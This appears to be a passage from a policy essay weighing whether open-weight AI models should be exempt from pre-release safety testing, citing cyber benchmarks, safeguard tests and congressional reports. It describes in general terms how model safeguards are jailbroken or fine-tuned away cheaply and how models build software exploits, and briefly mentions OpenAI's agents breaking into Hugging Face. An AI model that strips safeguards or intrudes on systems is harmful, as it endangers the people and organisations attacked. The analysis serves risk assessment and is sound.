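The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), the Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, so the framework's frank discussion of the risks is somewhat more credible.

### How far open models trail closed ones

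An exemption does little harm while open models are too weak to be dangerous. In 2024 they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to an estimate that Özcan and colleagues cite. Estimates for 2026 are at the lower end of that range.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into an index of general capability. It found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months for October 2025, so the gap in general capability has not been shrinking steadily. CAISI measured a wider gap in April, when it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier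 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI evaluated a single model, while Epoch AI averaged over the best open models of the period.

A test of one dangerous skill is more useful to a regulator than an average over every skill, and most of the recent evidence concerns hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

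The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so these results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what any of them could do to a well-run bank. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A model with a high general ranking isn't necessarily good at hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one test of front-end coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running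 an attacker's own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

Z.AI's next model did better. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking skills. In September its researchers compared that model with GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the ExploitBench results:

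GLM-5.3: 50 ÷ 410 attempts = 12 percent

Mythos Preview: 56 ÷ 410 attempts = 14 percent

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison, but other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In tests by Irregular, a security research firm, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

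If a review covers only closed models, an open-weight model outside it is therefore likely to have a given hacking skill about half a year after closed models do. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, but it helps only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities.

### Whether safeguards survive release

People sometimes get past a model's safeguards by wording a request cleverly, which researchers call jailbreaking. Closed models can be jailbroken too, but their developers can respond by adding a new filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that has published a model's weights can't add a filter to the copies other people run, and those people can also train the safeguards away.

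The open models of 2026 did poorly even against jailbreaking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The government institutes found a similar weakness in tests they chose themselves. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work, and AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

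CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 somewhat more resistant to jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models, although it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models are expensive to run and retrain, so the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced groups. A price of $1,200 makes this less reassuring. They also concede that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users need no skill.

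Few of the surveyed defenses last. Current methods for teaching a model to refuse, or to forget dangerous knowledge, often fail after a small amount of further training, and tests can overstate their strength. Removing hazardous material from the data before training begins works best. Models that never learned the material resist later tampering far better, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information. The approach also looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

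So a developer can't make a dangerous open-weight model acceptable by training it to refuse harmful requests. This supports Salvador's suggestion that testers fine-tune a model themselves when its developer plans to publish the weights.

### What has changed since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the federal government's main assessment of open-weight models. The agency examined their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

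That conclusion was reasonable in the month when Llama 3.1 405B came out. The method is still sound, but the facts have changed. A downloadable model now builds working attacks on browser software nearly as often as a model that its developer had considered too dangerous to sell. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models of similar skill come with filters and monitoring, so they are harder for an attacker to use.

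In one reported case of harm, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is a serious warning, but it doesn't settle how much risk open weights add. It isn't clear from this account whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's own service, or how far someone without the model would have got.

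Marginal risk also falls with each release. Once GLM-5.3 is public, a second open model with the same capabilities gives attackers little new. Tse and colleagues accept that reasoning for a single release, but warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each looked acceptable on its own.

### American companies and Chinese weights

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their staff had spent seven months on it, collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one assistant built this way handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*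 (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees found much of the use hard to track, but other figures suggest it is widespread. a16z, an investment firm that backs AI companies and is arguing for American open models, says that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. It also says that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30 percent of AI use in some weeks of 2025. That figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers switch easily between models, so it probably overstates the share among ordinary businesses.

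The chairmen compare the trend to the use of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. They warn that Chinese developers have begun to require separate agreements from some large commercial users, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that already has the weights can keep running them, so it depends on the developers mostly for future versions. That dependence still matters, because a model that nobody updates soon falls behind.

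*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the House report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. These would affect American users and developers. None of those listed would require Z.AI or Moonshot to submit a model for review before publishing it, and Congress would have great trouble enforcing such a requirement.

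### The case for an exemption

Open models clearly put pressure on prices. AISI compared the cost of tasks that an open and a closed model both solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50:

$12.50 ÷ $0.28 ≈ 45 times as much

The gap between GLM-5.2, at $6.12, and Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, was much smaller. Any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so hosts compete with one another as well as with closed developers.

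Security researchers benefit too. Some work on how models reason internally requires the weights, and AISI uses open models for part of its research. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in during the summer, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies' joint letter of July, makes the general argument that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both arguments are plausible, and the balance probably depends on whether the defender employs people who can put a new model to work in an afternoon, as Hugging Face does and most hospitals don't.

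Local control is the benefit with the fewest drawbacks. A clinic can keep patient records on its own machines, a user without a reliable connection can work offline, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. Nobody can switch off the copy they use, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost access in June.

These are all benefits of publishing weights, though, and a developer can still publish a model after testing it. They support an exemption only to the extent that the duties would stop or delay a release. A license with a year-long review would do that constantly, but a month of testing would do it much less, and a developer could run many of the tests while finishing the model. In their letter, the companies argue against prohibiting open weights, which is different from exempting them from tests. They also concede that modified versions are hard to trace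 or reverse.

The argument about China has the same difficulty. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* contends that fear of open models is ceding ground to Chinese developers. Duties that discouraged American releases would leave businesses with fewer alternatives to Qwen, but no federal law imposes such duties today, and American open models have fallen behind anyway. The House report attributes this to price and performance. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes it to irregular American releases, and says leading laboratories hold back even old models partly for fear of distillation. An exemption would remove an obstacle that hardly exists yet, and it wouldn't give these companies a reason to release open models.

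A small developer has a better claim to an exemption from testing than OpenAI does. Testing a model against determined tampering takes experts and computing power, which OpenAI has but a university laboratory may not. That is a reason to have the government or a shared body do the testing, or to exempt weak models, but it is a poor reason to exempt a small developer's very capable model.

### The case against an exemption

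Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that developers lose control of a model when they release its weights (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). David Sacks suspects regulatory capture. That is a fair suspicion about motive, but the tests of safeguards support Amodei's factual claim. Anthropic wants testing before release, not a ban on open weights, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. OpenAI and Google signed the companies' letter a day after it appeared.

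However, the best evidence of danger comes from a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which weakens the argument for ending an American exemption. Its developer, Z.AI, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and no American testing duty would have kept the model offline. Such a duty could prevent an American developer from publishing a more dangerous model. American closed models lead the best open ones by several months, so a company that published its best weights would give attackers those capabilities months sooner. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, anyone could have used it about five months before Anthropic reported on GLM-5.3. In the meantime, Fasano and colleagues report, defenders with early access to the closed model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

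Critics also worry that an exemption gives developers a reason to publish weights to avoid review. There is no known case of this, and developers mostly have a commercial reason not to do it, because a company that publishes its best model gives away a product it could sell. Even companies known for open weights have kept some strong models closed. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through a service.

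But a more burdensome review gives developers more reason to avoid it by publishing their models' weights. Under the White House framework, a developer would save 30 days by giving up its revenue from a closed model, which few would do. Under a drug-style license, it would save a year or more, and a company that couldn't win many paying customers anyway might well decide to publish. An exemption is therefore most likely to be abused under drug-style licensing, where it also removes the most review.

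The last worry is that users will leave reviewed models for unreviewed ones. Users are moving toward open models, but the timing doesn't suggest that the exemption caused it. The House investigation of companies using Chinese models began in April 2026, four months before officials described the exemption to AI companies. Price and customization explain most of the shift, and interruptions to closed models, like the one in June, explain some of the rest. A review that often delayed or withdrew closed models would push more customers toward open ones, which an exemption would leave unreviewed.

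### Between exemption and equal treatment

Lawmakers don't have to choose between exempting all open-weight models and treating them exactly like closed ones.

| Option | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption below a capability threshold | Takes a screening test, and owes nothing more if the model is weak | Testers can underestimate a model |
| Duties before release only | Tests the model with its safeguards removed and reports the results | Nothing applies to dangers that people discover later |
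| Staged release | Gives testers and defenders access before everyone else | The last stage is irreversible |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Publishes weights on a schedule, after an independent evaluation, in return for legal protection | It binds only companies that want the protection |

A capability threshold would spare most open developers, since few of them make models near the frontier. The threshold has to be a fixed level of capability rather than a distance from the frontier, because GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the frontier and could still do nearly what Mythos Preview did. Tse and colleagues instead recommend a relative scale, with light measures for models well below the closed frontier and the most intensive ones for models beyond it.

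Suppose instead that the threshold were the ability to build a complete attack on ExploitBench. In the institutes' tests Kimi K3 failed to do this for any of the 41 flaws, so its developer would have had no further cyber duties. GLM-5.3 would have crossed the line. Tse and colleagues add that an open model should cross it at a lower level of measured skill than a closed one, because skilled users can get more out of the weights than the developer did. Somebody has to run the screening test first, but the computing cost is modest. AISI's ten runs of the simulated network attack on GLM-5.2 would have cost about:

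10 × $46 = $460

The experts who design the tests and interpret the results cost far more, and they are the main constraint on any agency that has to test many models.

**Duties before release only** would limit open-weight developers' obligations to things they can actually do. They would have to test the model, secure the weights until publication and publish what they found, but not monitor users or recall copies. An article in Tech Policy Press discusses a common objection, that testing is pointless because bad actors will use a version without the guardrails. To show the danger, it describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This is an objection to testing the wrong version of a model, not to testing itself. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release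 and judge them by the worst result, which would show whether such an answer was any use to a novice.

Voluntary practice falls well short of this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but only 75 percent of the models had any safety-specific fields, and those often contained general disclaimers that didn't explain how the model had been tested. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest. Only 21 percent had an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce many of these policies, because standard open-source software licenses grant broad rights that conflict with them and developers can't see who breaks the rules. A legal duty to report test results would therefore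 add more than a duty to publish a use policy.

Publishing bad test results doesn't stop a release, so lawmakers would still have to decide whether anyone can block one. If the decision is the developer's alone, this option only requires disclosure. Letting an official block a release because of the results would allow a stop order before the weights are public, when it can still work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). Its reviews would start as voluntary and could later become binding.

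**Staged release** already happens without a law requiring it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on July 23. They ran only some of their tests, but the assessment shows that a government can learn something important about an open-weight model in a week if the developer offers it as a service first. A compulsory waiting period of a few weeks before the weights are published would make such assessments routine and cost the developer little, because the developer could sell access in the meantime.

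GLM-5.3 shows the limits of letting a developer control its own staged release. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, present this as a good example. Yet their framework says that a full open release is appropriate only if the risk stays broadly acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". GLM-5.3 can build browser attacks, and its safeguards can be removed for $1,200, so it would have trouble meeting that standard. The staged release gave defenders some time, but nobody outside Z.AI could require the company to stop before publishing the weights.

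**The Manhattan Institute's safe harbor** is an exemption from antitrust law, not from safety review. AI companies want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but antitrust law makes cooperation between competitors risky. Under the proposal, Congress would protect companies that cooperate in this way. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

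American companies release few open models because they see little advantage in publishing them. The proposal addresses this, but its schedule is hard to set. If American companies published weights a year after a model's launch, and Chinese open models stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, the American weights would be five to eight months behind the Chinese ones. Some businesses would accept that for a model they trusted more. To compete on capability, though, the companies would have to publish within about half a year, when a model like Mythos Preview may still be too dangerous to release. The evaluator would then face pressure to approve models on time, and delaying publication whenever a model failed would make the schedule less predictable than proposed.
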